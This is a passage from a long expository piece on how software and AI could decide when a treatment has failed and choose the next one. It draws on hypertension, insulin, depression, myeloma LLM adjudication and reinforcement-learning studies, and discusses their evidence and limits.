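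Home monitors are cheaper and more practical, but they need their own thresholds. According to Jones and colleagues, 140/90 in the clinic corresponds to about 135/85 at home, and 160/100 to 145/90. A program that applied the clinic threshold to home readings would wrongly classify an average of 138/87 as controlled. Home readings also miss night-time pressure. *Resistant and refractory hypertension* counts a patient as truly resistant if clinic pressure is high and either daytime pressure reaches 135/85 or night-time pressure reaches 120/70, so some patients with normal daytime readings at home would still be resistant.

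### Missed doses

In the last step of the Resolve to Save Lives protocol, the health worker checks that the patient is taking the tablets. Most clinics do this by asking. A laboratory can check the patient's answer by testing urine for the drugs.

*How to Screen for Non-Adherence to Antihypertensive Therapy* describes a test that checks 5 to 10 ml of urine for 40 common blood pressure drugs. If a prescribed drug is absent, the patient has not taken it for at least four half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a dose). For amlodipine that is at least 5.8 days, so the test would probably still detect the drug in a patient who takes it every other day. The equipment costs roughly $250,000 to $300,000. Most British teaching hospitals have it, but a rural health centre would have to send samples away.

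*Evaluation of the dose-related concentration approach in therapeutic drug monitoring* explains that the test can be wrong in both directions. The body breaks down some drugs, particularly those in amlodipine's class, so thoroughly that the laboratory may not detect them in a patient who took them. Hydrochlorothiazide leaves the body slowly and may show up in someone who often skips it. Amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide are both in the five-step protocol.

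Even so, the tests detect a good deal of non-adherence that patients' own reports and pharmacy records miss. In a pooled analysis reported in *Rethinking Resistant Hypertension*, 35% of patients with apparent resistance were not taking their drugs as prescribed. The figure was 25% in studies that used indirect methods, such as questionnaires, pill counts and refill records, and 44% in studies that used direct methods, such as drug tests or watching patients take their tablets. The gap suggests a lot of undisclosed non-adherence, though the two figures come from different studies, and individual results ranged from 3% to 86%.

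Patients who miss some doses can still have resistant hypertension. *An Update on Refractory Hypertension* describes urine tests of 40 patients with refractory hypertension, of whom 16 were taking all their drugs, 18 were taking some and 6 were taking none. Yet 21 of the 40 were taking at least five drugs, so about five patients had skipped at least one drug and were still taking more than the definition of resistance requires. A program that blocked stronger treatment whenever one drug was missing would block it for these patients.

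Non-adherence rates also depend on where the patients come from. *Measuring adherence to antihypertensive medication using an objective test in older adults* found non-adherence below 5% in ordinary general practice. Only two-thirds of the patients approached could provide a sample, and the rest may have included more people skipping tablets, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference from specialist clinics. *Monitoring antihypertensive drug concentrations to determine nonadherence in hypertensive patients* found a rate between those of general practice and specialist clinics, with 78.2% adherence by blood test and a higher risk of missed doses among patients with resistant hypertension. It seems sensible to test patients whose third drug has failed rather than everyone with high blood pressure.

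In the general-practice study, patients' accounts of their adherence also had no apparent relation to the test results. This is a problem for any software that relies on patients' answers, including renewal systems that ask whether a drug works.

If a program adds a fourth blood pressure drug for a patient who is skipping the first three, the patient will most likely skip the fourth too. The more dangerous possibility is that the patient later takes all four as prescribed, perhaps because a hospital nurse gives them each morning, and their blood pressure falls too far.

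### Doses, other medicines and hidden diseases

Software is well suited to checking whether a patient has been prescribed three drugs of different types, whether one is a diuretic, and how each dose compares with the maximum. Jones and colleagues recommend a calcium channel blocker such as amlodipine, an ACE inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker such as losartan, and chlorthalidone or indapamide as the diuretic. A patient taking hydrochlorothiazide may therefore be able to switch diuretics before adding a fourth drug.

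The record is less likely to show why a dose is low. A patient may be on amlodipine 5 mg because 10 mg made their ankles swell, in which case 5 mg is their highest tolerated dose. Or they may not have had an adequate trial because of clinical inertia, a clinician's failure to change treatment when results warrant it. If no one recorded the reason, the program has to ask for it.

Patients also need to be asked about substances that interfere with treatment. According to the guideline, about 20% of adults with high blood pressure regularly use non-prescription medicines that can raise it or weaken their treatment. These medicines, commonly anti-inflammatory painkillers and nasal decongestants, rarely appear in a medical record. Some prescription drugs have the same effect. Software can find those easily, but deciding what to do about them is harder, since a patient with cancer may need to stay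 on a drug that raises their blood pressure.

The remaining check is for secondary hypertension, which is high blood pressure caused by another disease. These patients' blood pressure really is high and the standard drugs are failing, but the next standard drug may be the wrong treatment. The causes include kidney disease, narrowed kidney arteries and sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Another is primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands make too much aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt.

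Low potassium is a well-known clue to primary aldosteronism, but a rule that orders the test only when potassium is low would miss patients. Jones and colleagues now recommend screening everyone with resistant hypertension, whatever their potassium level. The test compares blood levels of aldosterone and renin, a kidney enzyme. Patients can keep taking most of their drugs during testing, but the American Heart Association makes an exception for drugs that block aldosterone, such as spironolactone.

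Spironolactone is also the guideline's recommended fourth drug for patients whose kidneys work well enough. A program that goes straight from the third drug to the fourth therefore makes the test harder to do properly, and may partly treat the disease without anyone knowing it is there. The drug also has risks for wrongly labelled patients. Between 4% and 40% of adults with resistant hypertension cannot tolerate it, because of hormonal side effects or a rise in potassium, which can be dangerous.

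### From 100 apparent cases to the truly resistant

Combining the Spanish figure with the pooled adherence figures gives a rough estimate of how many of 100 apparent cases are truly resistant. The estimate excludes the 37.5 patients whose blood pressure is normal outside the clinic, and then those among the remaining 62.5 who miss doses.

| Share missing doses | Removed: normal outside the clinic | Removed: missed doses | Remaining |
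|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (indirect methods) | 37.5 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| 35% (all methods) | 37.5 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| 44% (direct methods) | 37.5 | 27.5 | 35.0 |

The middle estimate of about 41 holds only if patients with a white-coat effect miss doses as often as the others. They probably miss fewer, since their drugs are evidently working. If all 35 non-adherent patients had high pressure outside the clinic, only 27.5 would remain.

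These sources give no similar fraction for inadequate doses. The 20% for interfering medicines is hard to use, because a patient who takes a painkiller may have a high reading for another reason. If the medicines caused the high reading in every such case, the 41 would fall to about 32. Patients with a secondary cause stay in the count because their resistance is real.

*Resistant Hypertension: Integration of Novel Agents and Interventional Approaches in Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 91 studies that found a higher fraction. In those studies, 14.7% of treated patients had apparent resistance and 10.3% still had it after the researchers excluded other explanations, or about 70 of every 100 apparent cases. The difference may partly be because many studies could not apply every check, or relied on the indirect ones. The Spanish registry also used the older 140/90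 threshold, so its fraction may not hold at 130/80.

Roughly 30 to 70 of the 100 are truly resistant, so a program that gave all 100 a fourth drug would treat dozens of people for resistance they do not have.

### What software can check more consistently

Physicians often skip these checks too. Guidelines recommend ambulatory monitoring, but it is not widely used, according to *Resistant Hypertension: Disease Burden and Emerging Treatment Options*. A doctor who sees a reading of 158/92 in a ten-minute appointment may have no home readings to compare it with and little time to ask about decongestants.

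A program can require a week of home readings before stepping up treatment, compare the average with the right threshold, and ask every patient the same questions about painkillers and missed tablets. It can also order the aldosterone test before it proposes spironolactone. Simple rules are enough for all of this. In the British HOME BP trial, software already acted on average home readings instead of single clinic ones.

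The same goes for adherence, even with weak methods. Suppose that 44 of 100 patients with apparent resistance are missing doses, and that checking refill records and questionnaires for all 100 would identify 25 of them. A clinic that orders an accurate urine test for one patient in five would find about 9. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the 25% and 44% come from different patients, but a mediocre check can easily find more of these patients than an accurate test if it is used on everyone and the test is ordered for only a few. The program could then reserve the urine test for patients whose refills look regular but whose blood pressure is still high.

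Jones and colleagues report that home monitoring alone lowers blood pressure only modestly, but lowers it more when combined with support such as education, telehealth counselling or dose changes under a pre-specified algorithm. Trials of smartphone apps that only sent reminders and stored or transmitted readings found no benefit over home monitoring without the app. The advantage of software here probably depends on whether the software or a person acts on the data it collects.

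### When the record omits the reason for a change

A system also has to work out which earlier treatments failed, usually from old records. Cancer researchers face the same difficulty when they count lines of therapy, the successive stages of a patient's treatment. A new line often, but not always, means the last one stopped working. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, one planned line can include several drugs, a transplant, then a single maintenance drug. Records show when drugs were started and stopped, but seldom what the clinician intended.

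In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb tested whether a language model could count lines of therapy. They used the histories of 136 myeloma patients whose lines clinicians had already identified for an earlier study. They gave OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5-mini each patient's treatments in order, with dates, clinical context and a set of written rules. At each of 780 changes of treatment, the model had to decide whether a new line had begun.

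The system disagreed with the clinicians on 56 treatment changes, so it was right about 93% of the time. But patients averaged nearly six changes each, and one mistake is enough to put a patient on the wrong line of treatment. After clinicians had reviewed a random 14% of patients, the system had every change right for only 68.8% of the others.

The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change. The error rates below are calculated from the study's counts.

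| Type of change | Number | Clinicians called it a new line | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a different drug class | 488 | 99.4% | 3 (0.6%) |
| Transplant treatment started, added or removed | 68 | 82% | 19 (28%) |
| Same two-drug combination repeated | 17 | 47% | 8 (47%) |
| Immunomodulatory drug removed | 9 | 33% | 4 (44%) |
| All changes | 780 | 90.5% | 56 (7%) |

The difficulty is clearest when a patient takes two drugs, stops, and later restarts the same two. The gap may have been a planned break in a treatment that was working, or the cancer may have returned. Oni and colleagues note that clinicians typically settle such cases using context that isn't in the record. The model did little better than chance on the 17 treatment changes of this kind.

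The study mainly proposes a way to choose which patients clinicians should review. The method groups similar changes and tracks how often clinicians overturn the model's decision in each group. It estimates the chance that a decision is wrong as (e + 4π) / (n + 4), where n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians treat that kind of change. The starting estimate dominates at first, but the observed error rate outweighs it as clinicians check more decisions.

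Suppose clinicians have checked six decisions on repeated combinations and overturned three, and π is 0.5. The estimated chance that such a decision is wrong is (3 + 2) / (6 + 4), or 0.5. For a switch between drug classes, with 48 checks, no reversals and a π of 0.02, it is about 0.0015. Multiplying the chances that each decision is right gives a score for the whole patient. A patient with five such switches and one repeated combination scores just under 0.5, almost entirely because of the repeated combination, and goes near the front of the queue.

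In simulations on groups of 100 patients, clinicians had to review 44.6% of the group to leave uncorrected errors in no more than 5% of all patients. When patients were selected at random, clinicians had to review 81.9%. Selecting them by the model's stated confidence required reviewing 62.2%, largely because that confidence was at least 8 out of 10 for 96% of the changes.

The 44.6% is somewhat optimistic because it depends on knowing the true error rate, which a real team would not know. The method's own estimate of the error reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients. The actual error by then was 2.1%, so the method is cautious. The simulated groups also all came from the same 136 people, and the reference answers were the clinicians' judgments, which could be wrong.

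A stronger model might apply the written rules better, but it could not recover an intention that nobody recorded. Oni and colleagues were assembling groups of patients for research, where an error distorts the comparison. In a system that chose treatments, the same error could rule out a drug that the patient had only paused, or lead the system to choose one that had already failed.

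## Fixed rules for choosing the next treatment

Once a system has established that a treatment has failed, the simplest way to choose the next one is to follow a written rule. The rule needs inputs, such as a week of glucose readings, and a check for exclusions, such as kidney disease that makes a drug unsafe. It then gives the size of the next step, how long to wait, and what to measure afterwards. It also needs a stopping rule for patients who don't improve, so that a program doesn't keep raising the dose of a drug that isn't working.

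### A basal insulin algorithm

Insulin for type 2 diabetes is a useful example because the rules are numerical and patients can measure the result at home. Most patients try other drugs first, and *Type 2 Diabetes* (2026), a review for family physicians, estimates that up to 15% of cases need insulin. Treatment usually starts with basal insulin, a long-acting form that controls glucose between meals and overnight. People vary widely in how much they need, so clinicians start with a low dose and adjust it in small steps (titration).

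The American Diabetes Association's *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024) gives a starting dose and steps for adjusting it, and its *Insulin Intensification in Type 2 Diabetes* (2024) lists what to add when adjusting the dose is not enough. The table combines the two. The target range and the dose ceiling are common American recommendations.

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| Start | 10 units a day, or 0.1 to 0.2 units per kg of body weight |
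| Fasting glucose above 130 mg/dL | Add 2 units every three days |
| Fasting glucose 80 to 130 mg/dL | Keep the dose |
| Fasting glucose below 80 mg/dL | Subtract 2 units every three days |
| Hypoglycaemia (low glucose, usually under 70 mg/dL) | Look for a cause; if there is none, cut the dose by 10% to 20% |
| Dose reaches 0.5 units per kg a day | Stop raising it |
| Long-term glucose still above goal | Add a GLP-1 drug if the patient is not on one, or add mealtime insulin, starting with 4 units or 10% of the basal dose at the largest meal |

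Suppose two patients each weigh 80 kg, so each has a dose ceiling of 40 units of insulin. Both start on 10 units and have an average fasting glucose of 186 mg/dL at the first review. Every 2 extra units lower that average by 10 mg/dL in the first patient but by only 2 mg/dL in the second.

| Day | Responding patient | Non-responding patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 186, dose rises to 12 | 186, dose rises to 12 |
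| 9 | 166, dose rises to 16 | 182, dose rises to 16 |
| 21 | 126, dose stays at 22 | 174, dose rises to 24 |
| 45 | 126, dose stays at 22 | 158, dose rises to 40 |
| 48 | 126, dose stays at 22 | 156, ceiling reached |

The first patient is on the right dose within three weeks. If she later has an unexplained low reading, the rule cuts her dose to between 18 and 20 units. The second patient reaches the ceiling after almost seven weeks, and the program moves on to a GLP-1 drug or 4 units of mealtime insulin.

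By then the program has correctly determined that basal insulin is not enough, but it has no data on why. The patient may be skipping injections or eating late at night. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem*, a review of connected insulin pens, notes that irregular late eating can interfere with these algorithms, and that the ideal basal dose keeps glucose roughly level between bedtime and morning. If the second patient goes to bed at 240 and wakes at 156, his glucose already falls by 84 overnight, and more basal insulin could push it too low while he sleeps. A rule that uses only fasting glucose would keep adding insulin until the dose reached the ceiling.

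The numbers in these rules also depend on who wrote them. *The glucose management of gestational diabetes in the UK*, a survey of hospitals that treat diabetes in pregnancy, found that the fastest protocol raised basal insulin by up to 4 units a day and the slowest by 0.3. At those rates, a patient who needed 12 more units would get them in three days at one hospital and 40 days at another.

### Testing insulin rules on a smart speaker

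*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested rules like these in 32 adults from four Stanford primary care clinics. For half of them, a clinician chose a starting dose, a target range and the dose steps. These patients then spent about two minutes a day telling an Amazon smart speaker their fasting glucose and how much insulin they had taken, and the speaker told them their next dose. The AI handled only the conversation and fixed rules set the dose, which puts the system at about A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. The other patients had usual care, with an online log and a speaker that reminded them to fill it in.

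| Over eight weeks | Voice assistant (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Reached the glucose goal | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Average change in fasting glucose | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of non-severe hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

The assistant reduced the dose after each of the 11 low readings in its group, without a clinician. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but only 16 people used the assistant, so the true rate could still be as high as about 17%.

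There are other reasons for caution. Glucose got worse under usual care, which Nayak and colleagues acknowledge may have exaggerated the benefit. Patients reported most of the data themselves. Those using the assistant logged data on 50 of 56 days on average, and less diligent patients would probably do worse. Clinicians also had to change the assistant's settings for four of the 16 patients using it, in one case to raise the dose themselves.

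The trial tested how quickly rules can find the right dose of a drug that a clinician has already chosen. Three patients using the assistant did not reach the goal and might need a different treatment, but the trial did not test how well rules would choose one.

### Rules in depression care

In depression, the nearest equivalent is measurement-based care. Patients fill in questionnaires about symptoms and side effects at each visit, and a schedule links their scores to dose changes or a switch of drug. A trial of 120 outpatients in Beijing, published in 2015, limited both groups to the same two antidepressants, paroxetine and mirtazapine, to isolate the effect of this approach. After 24 weeks, 73.8% of the measurement-based group were in remission, compared with 28.8% of the group whose psychiatrists used their own judgment.

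*Measurement-Based Care to Enhance Antidepressant Treatment Outcomes in Major Depressive Disorder* (Husain, Nigah and colleagues, 2025) repeated this design with 154 patients in seven Pakistani cities. The measurement-based group again reached remission faster, in a median of four weeks instead of eight. At week 12, 71.9% were in remission, compared with 51.5% under standard care. By week 24 the rates were 73.4% and 62.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. These percentages exclude patients who had dropped out. If all of them are counted as not in remission, the week-24 rates are 62% and 54%.

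The measurement-based groups did about equally well in the two trials, so most of the difference between the trials' results comes from the comparison groups. Husain and colleagues suggest that repeated research assessments may have helped the patients in standard care. Rules seem to help most where usual care is poor. Both trials also excluded anyone who had already failed to respond to either drug or could not tolerate it, so they provide little evidence about patients with a history of failed treatment.

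The German Algorithm Project addressed that question more directly. Adli, Wiethoff and colleagues (2017), in *How Effective Is Algorithm-Guided Treatment for Depressed Inpatients?*, analyzed 429 patients at ten psychiatric hospitals. Three groups followed strict algorithms that differed in the second step: adding lithium, raising the dose, or switching to another antidepressant. A fourth group received computerized advice, and a fifth received usual care.

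Under the strict algorithms, everyone took a medium dose of one antidepressant for four weeks, and staff then scored their symptoms on a 21-item Hamilton scale. A score of 9 or less counted as remission. If the score had fallen by more than 8 points or more than 30% but was still above 9, the patient could stay on the treatment for another two weeks. Patients who improved less went on to the next step. For example, a patient whose score fell from 26 to 17 could have the extra two weeks, while one whose score fell from 26 to 19 would move on.

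The computerized system gave less specific advice. Every two weeks, it used data from 650 earlier patients to estimate the current patient's chance of responding. If the chance was low, it gave a general recommendation, such as "consider augmentation or switch to another compound".

| Group | Patients | Median days to remission | Remission during the trial | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, add lithium | 86 | 42 | 59.3% | 40.7% |
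| Algorithm, raise dose | 91 | 37 | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Algorithm, switch drug | 89 | 40 | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Computerized advice | 79 | 45 | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Usual care | 84 | 45 | 50.0% | 19.0% |

Patients whose algorithm raised the dose or switched the drug recovered significantly faster than those in usual care. The difference between the lithium group and usual care narrowly missed significance, and the computerized advice made no difference. Among patients who reached remission, those in the computerized group were more likely than those in usual care to have received too low a dose of an antidepressant. Adli and colleagues conclude that explicit if-then rules help but vaguer guidance does not.

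The dropout figures make this less certain. In each of the first four groups, the last two columns add up to 100%, so every patient who stayed in the protocol reached remission. The usual-care dropout figure is lower partly because fewer kinds of departure counted as dropping out. The analysis of recovery times also assumed that patients who left would have responded as well as those who stayed. In a simple count of everyone who reached remission during the trial, the five groups did not differ significantly.

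The trial also mainly tested the first step. Of the 266 patients on strict algorithms, 45.1% reached remission during that step and 36.1% dropped out, leaving about 50 to start a second treatment. About half of these reached remission, but 50 people divided among three strategies are too few to show which is best.

### Trials with weaker results

Rkman, Nielsen and colleagues reviewed seven randomized trials, including the Beijing trial and two from the German project, in *Algorithm-guided treatment for major depressive disorder versus treatment as usual* (2026). Five of the seven found a significant benefit on their main measure of remission or response. The two that did not were the largest and together included 1,900 patients, more than half the total. All seven raised concerns about bias, partly because clinicians and patients knew which treatment they were following.

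One of the two was PReDicT, a primary care trial that Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues reported in *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* (2021). Software predicted in the first two weeks whether a patient's antidepressant would work and suggested a change if it probably would not. After eight weeks, 55.9% of these patients had responded, compared with 51.8% in usual care. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* notes that the predictions were right only 57.5% of the time and that clinicians did not have to act on them.

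Weak or optional advice could explain the results of both PReDicT and the German computerized group, but it doesn't explain those of the other neutral trial, which used a stepwise algorithm with set decision points. That trial had lost more than 40% of its algorithm patients by week six, compared with 34.5% in usual care.

Tailoring a rule to the individual does not guarantee a better result. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in type 1 diabetes that compared a dose calculator that adapted to each user with an ordinary one. Glucose control was no better with the adaptive calculator. Users accepted 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% for the ordinary one, and a recommended dose does little good if patients override it. The analysis included only 33 people.

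Larger trials may settle some of this. *Optimization of measurement-based care (OMBC) for depression* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets out a trial of 900 patients at eight Chinese centres. *Standard Versus Enhanced Measurement-Based Care Effectiveness for Depression (EMBED)* (Lam, Michalak and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial comparing two forms of measurement-based care, so it will provide less evidence on whether either is better than usual care.

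### Clinical inertia

Rkman and colleagues attribute the benefit to regular measurement and to rules that require a response when a patient has not improved. They doubt that it comes from any particular sequence of drugs. If they are right, rules help mainly by reducing clinical inertia.

In the insulin trial, patients in usual care had an average of 1.6 dose changes in eight weeks, although 12 of the 16 never reached their goal. A rule requiring a dose review every three days would give 18 chances to change the dose in that time. In the Beijing depression trial, the 59 patients in standard care had a total of 23 treatment changes in 24 weeks, although most did not reach remission. The 61 patients in measurement-based care had 44.

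Figures from routine care are harder to interpret. *Concordance of the treatment patterns for major depressive disorders* compared the records of 19,955 patients in Shanghai with a Canadian treatment algorithm. Among patients who changed treatment after a recommended first-line drug, only 27% did so as the algorithm advised, and changes often came too early or too late. Atman Health (2026), a company developing heart-failure software, cites registries in which only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four main drug classes. Some of the others may have been unable to tolerate those doses, so the figure may not reflect inertia alone.

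Treatment is often slow for practical reasons. Nayak and colleagues say that clinicians typically adjust insulin at visits three to six months apart, when they have little time and other problems to deal with. The responding patient above needed six dose increases, which would take well over a year at one per visit, with visits every three months, instead of 18 days. A clinician could make larger increases, but would then learn less about how the patient responds to a small one.

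A physician may rightly leave treatment unchanged because a patient's blood pressure is normal at home, but a simple count of treatment changes would classify this as inertia. The trials show that fixed rules lead to earlier treatment decisions, but provide much weaker evidence that the rules lead to good choices when the next step does not suit the patient.

### Where fixed rules break down

Some sets of rules have no next step for a patient who has tried every listed treatment. The Resolve to Save Lives blood-pressure protocol avoids this by ending with referral to a specialist. But a program whose last instruction is to continue treatment and review in four weeks can repeat that instruction indefinitely to someone whose treatment has failed.

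A missing value can stop a rule much earlier. If a heart-failure program requires a kidney test from the past two weeks and the latest is seven months old, the program can order a new test, use the old result, or do nothing. Doing nothing leaves the patient on a treatment that isn't working, just as clinical inertia does. The voice assistant adjusted a dose only when the glucose and insulin data met strict requirements, which worked because patients logged data on most days. Some connected pens record only mealtime insulin. *Insulin pens and the digital ecosystem* warns that patients must then enter their basal doses themselves, and that these entries may be missing or differ from the prescription.

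Other failures come from situations the rules do not cover. Suppose the responding patient, stable on 22 units, takes steroids for a lung disease, and they raise her fasting glucose. The program adds 2 units every three days and reaches 34 units after 18 days. She then finishes the steroids and needs 22 units again. Lowering the dose at the same rate takes another 18 days, and for most of that time she is taking too much insulin. The rule for hypoglycaemia would lower the dose faster, but only after her glucose had fallen too low. A clinician who knew about the steroids could plan the reduction in advance, and so could a program with a rule for them.

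The hardest failures to foresee involve two rules that are each correct on their own. For example, a woman with heart failure and kidney disease might attend a clinic that runs a separate program for each condition. The heart-failure program recommends adding spironolactone, and the kidney program recommends raising her dose of an ACE inhibitor, which she takes for both conditions. Both changes can raise her potassium.

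Suppose her potassium is 4.8 mmol/L, each change would raise it by 0.3, and each program acts only if the latest result is below 5.0.

| Which program acts first | Treatment change | Expected potassium |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure program | Spironolactone added, ACE inhibitor unchanged | 5.1 |
| Kidney program | ACE inhibitor raised, no spironolactone | 5.1 |
| Both, using the same blood test | Both changes | 5.4 |

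In the first two cases, her treatment depends on which program happened to run first. In the third, both programs follow their rules exactly, and together they push her potassium well above the limit. A shared safety check would prevent this by allowing one change at a time. But someone would still have to decide which drug she should get, or whether to treat her high potassium so that she could take both. That depends on how severe each disease is and whether something else, such as a salt substitute, is raising her potassium. Every pair of protocols needs such a check, so a clinic with ten protocols has 45 pairs to consider.

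The German trial gives little evidence on such conflicts. Adli and colleagues excluded patients with a medical condition that ruled out any of the study treatments, such as kidney disease, which limits the use of lithium.

### Rules combined with language models

Two companies with contracts under ADVOCATE, a federal programme for autonomous heart care, are trying to extend fixed rules to heart failure. Most of what is known about their designs so far comes from the companies themselves.

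Atman Health says it uses a language model to interpret records and talk to patients by phone and chat, while a separate rules engine makes every clinical decision. The engine is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. It checks for exclusions before proposing a drug and records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. Rahul Patel, the chief executive, argues that nobody can let a language model act alone "on reasoning nobody can examine". According to the company, the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of drugs with the conditions they treat, 6,900 titration profiles and more than 100 sets of questions for assessing symptoms.

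This design keeps the rules readable, so a reviewer can correct the one behind a bad decision. However, the decision still depends on what the language model extracts from the record. If the model misses that a patient has stopped a drug, the engine will apply a correct rule as if the patient were still taking it. If a decision needs twelve facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, about 11% of decisions will involve at least one wrong fact, though many of those errors may not change the treatment.

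The number of rules is not evidence of safety either, because it doesn't show how many patients have a combination of conditions that no rule covers, or how often the engine detects that no rule applies. Atman Health plans to study the software at one centre in shadow mode, meaning its recommendations will not affect care, before applying to the US Food and Drug Administration for authorization.

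Independent tests are also still to come. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* reports that Duke University will provide a way to test the programme's systems across five health systems and rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans shadow-mode use and randomized trials.

The other company, Updoc, is building a conversational agent with a set of rules written by clinicians. According to TechTarget, the rules check every action the agent proposes against approved protocols. They could, for example, block spironolactone for a patient whose potassium is too high. But because the rules check only proposed actions, they may not catch a failing treatment that the agent leaves in place.

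## Treatment policies learned from patient records

The main alternative to fixed rules is a learned policy, which a computer derives from past patients' records. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the choices that lead to the best results over a whole course of treatment.

One example is septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously low. International guidelines recommend norepinephrine first and suggest considering vasopressin if the pressure stays low, but clinicians have little evidence on when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to derive a rule for when to add vasopressin.

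### States, actions and rewards

The method treats each patient's record as a series of steps, in this case one per hour for up to 120 hours.

| Part | Meaning | In the vasopressin study |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the record shows about the patient at that step | Fixed facts such as age, plus 14 measures updated every hour |
| Action | The treatment choice | Start vasopressin, or do not |
| Reward | A score for what happened next | A mix of survival, blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) |
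| Policy | A rule that links each state to an action | The finished rule |

In notation, a patient in state s receives action a, and the computer records a reward r. The policy π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The total reward for a course of treatment is G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The computer estimates a value Q(s, a) for each choice, which is the total reward to expect if the patient gets action a now and the best available action at every later step:

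Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the value of the best action in the next state)

Because the next state is uncertain, the computer averages over the states that followed in similar patients. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q.

Suppose that starting vasopressin brings a reward of 1 this hour and leads to a state worth 50, while waiting brings a reward of 2 and leads to a state worth 46. With γ at 0.99, starting is worth 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5 and waiting is worth 2 + 0.99 × 46 = 47.5. The policy therefore starts the drug, even though waiting brings a higher reward in the first hour.

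People still make some of the most important decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, at 0.99, so a death 120 hours ahead keeps about 30% of its weight. At 0.95 it would keep about 0.2%, and the computer would mostly choose treatments that give good readings in the next few hours. The team also had to decide how many points to deduct for a death compared with a fall in blood pressure.

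For depression, the state would include the drugs a patient has already taken, the action would be the next treatment, and the reward might be remission. The state can only contain what someone recorded. If epilepsy records say only "first drug stopped", the computer can't distinguish patients whose seizures continued from patients who had a reaction such as a rash, so it learns the same answer for both. In the Glasgow epilepsy study, later treatment worked far more often after a reaction than after continued seizures.

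### Confounding by indication

Physicians tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, who are more likely to do badly on any drug. This can make a helpful treatment look harmful, a problem researchers call confounding by indication. In the invented figures below, the stronger drug reduces deaths by a fifth in both groups of patients.

| Invented figures | Given the stronger drug | Deaths | Not given it | Deaths |
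|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 200 | 16 (8%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 336 (33.6%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

If a computer can't distinguish sicker patients from less sick ones, it learns from the overall death rates, 33.6% with the drug and 18% without it, to withhold a drug that saves lives. If the record includes severity, the computer can compare equally sick patients and reach the right answer. It can't adjust for signs the physician noticed but didn't record, such as how grey a patient looked.

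A harsh treatment can also look better than it is, because a physician may withhold it from patients who seem too frail.

Confounding is probably a bigger problem after a first treatment has failed. Most patients get the same first-line drug whatever their condition, but the choice of a second depends on why the first one failed, what the patient fears and what the physician suspects. Physicians who learn from their own experience face the same bias, with far fewer patients and no statistical adjustment. A doctor who has watched a third of patients die on the stronger drug may come to distrust it, even if those patients were sicker to begin with.

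### Few records after several failures

The number of patients shrinks at each treatment step while the number of possible histories grows. Suppose 10,000 people start treatment for depression, 40% of them need a second drug, and 40% of those need a third, which leaves 1,600 people. With eight antidepressants, there are 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible three-drug sequences, so on average fewer than five people have followed each one. In a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients, such as people with kidney disease, there is about one person for every two sequences.

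Physicians favour some drugs, so a few drug sequences are common and many have no patients. Dropout further reduces the number of patients, as it did in STAR*D.

When few patients have taken the same drugs in the same order, a computer can share information between similar drugs or assume that the order of earlier drugs doesn't matter. Either approach may be reasonable, but there are few patients to check it against.

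### Testing a policy on old records

Trying an unproven policy on patients is risky, so researchers usually start with off-policy evaluation, which estimates how patients would have done under the new policy from records of treatments that clinicians chose themselves.

A common method for estimating a new policy's average total reward gives each past patient an importance weight based on how well their treatment fits the policy. At each decision, the computer divides the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians would choose it. It multiplies these ratios over the whole course of treatment to get the patient's weight, w. The estimate is Σ(w × G) / Σw, the weighted average of the patients' total rewards, G.

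For example, if clinicians start vasopressin in a quarter of patients in a certain state and the new policy would always start it, each patient who got it counts four times and the others are not counted. Nobody knows the true probabilities of clinicians' choices, so the computer has to estimate those as well.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that if a policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, its evaluation gives weight only to patients whose recorded treatments all match, which excludes most patients. Suppose a course involves ten independent decisions and the policy has a 50% chance of matching the clinician at each. The chance of matching throughout is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 recorded courses would match. About 1 of those would come from a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients.

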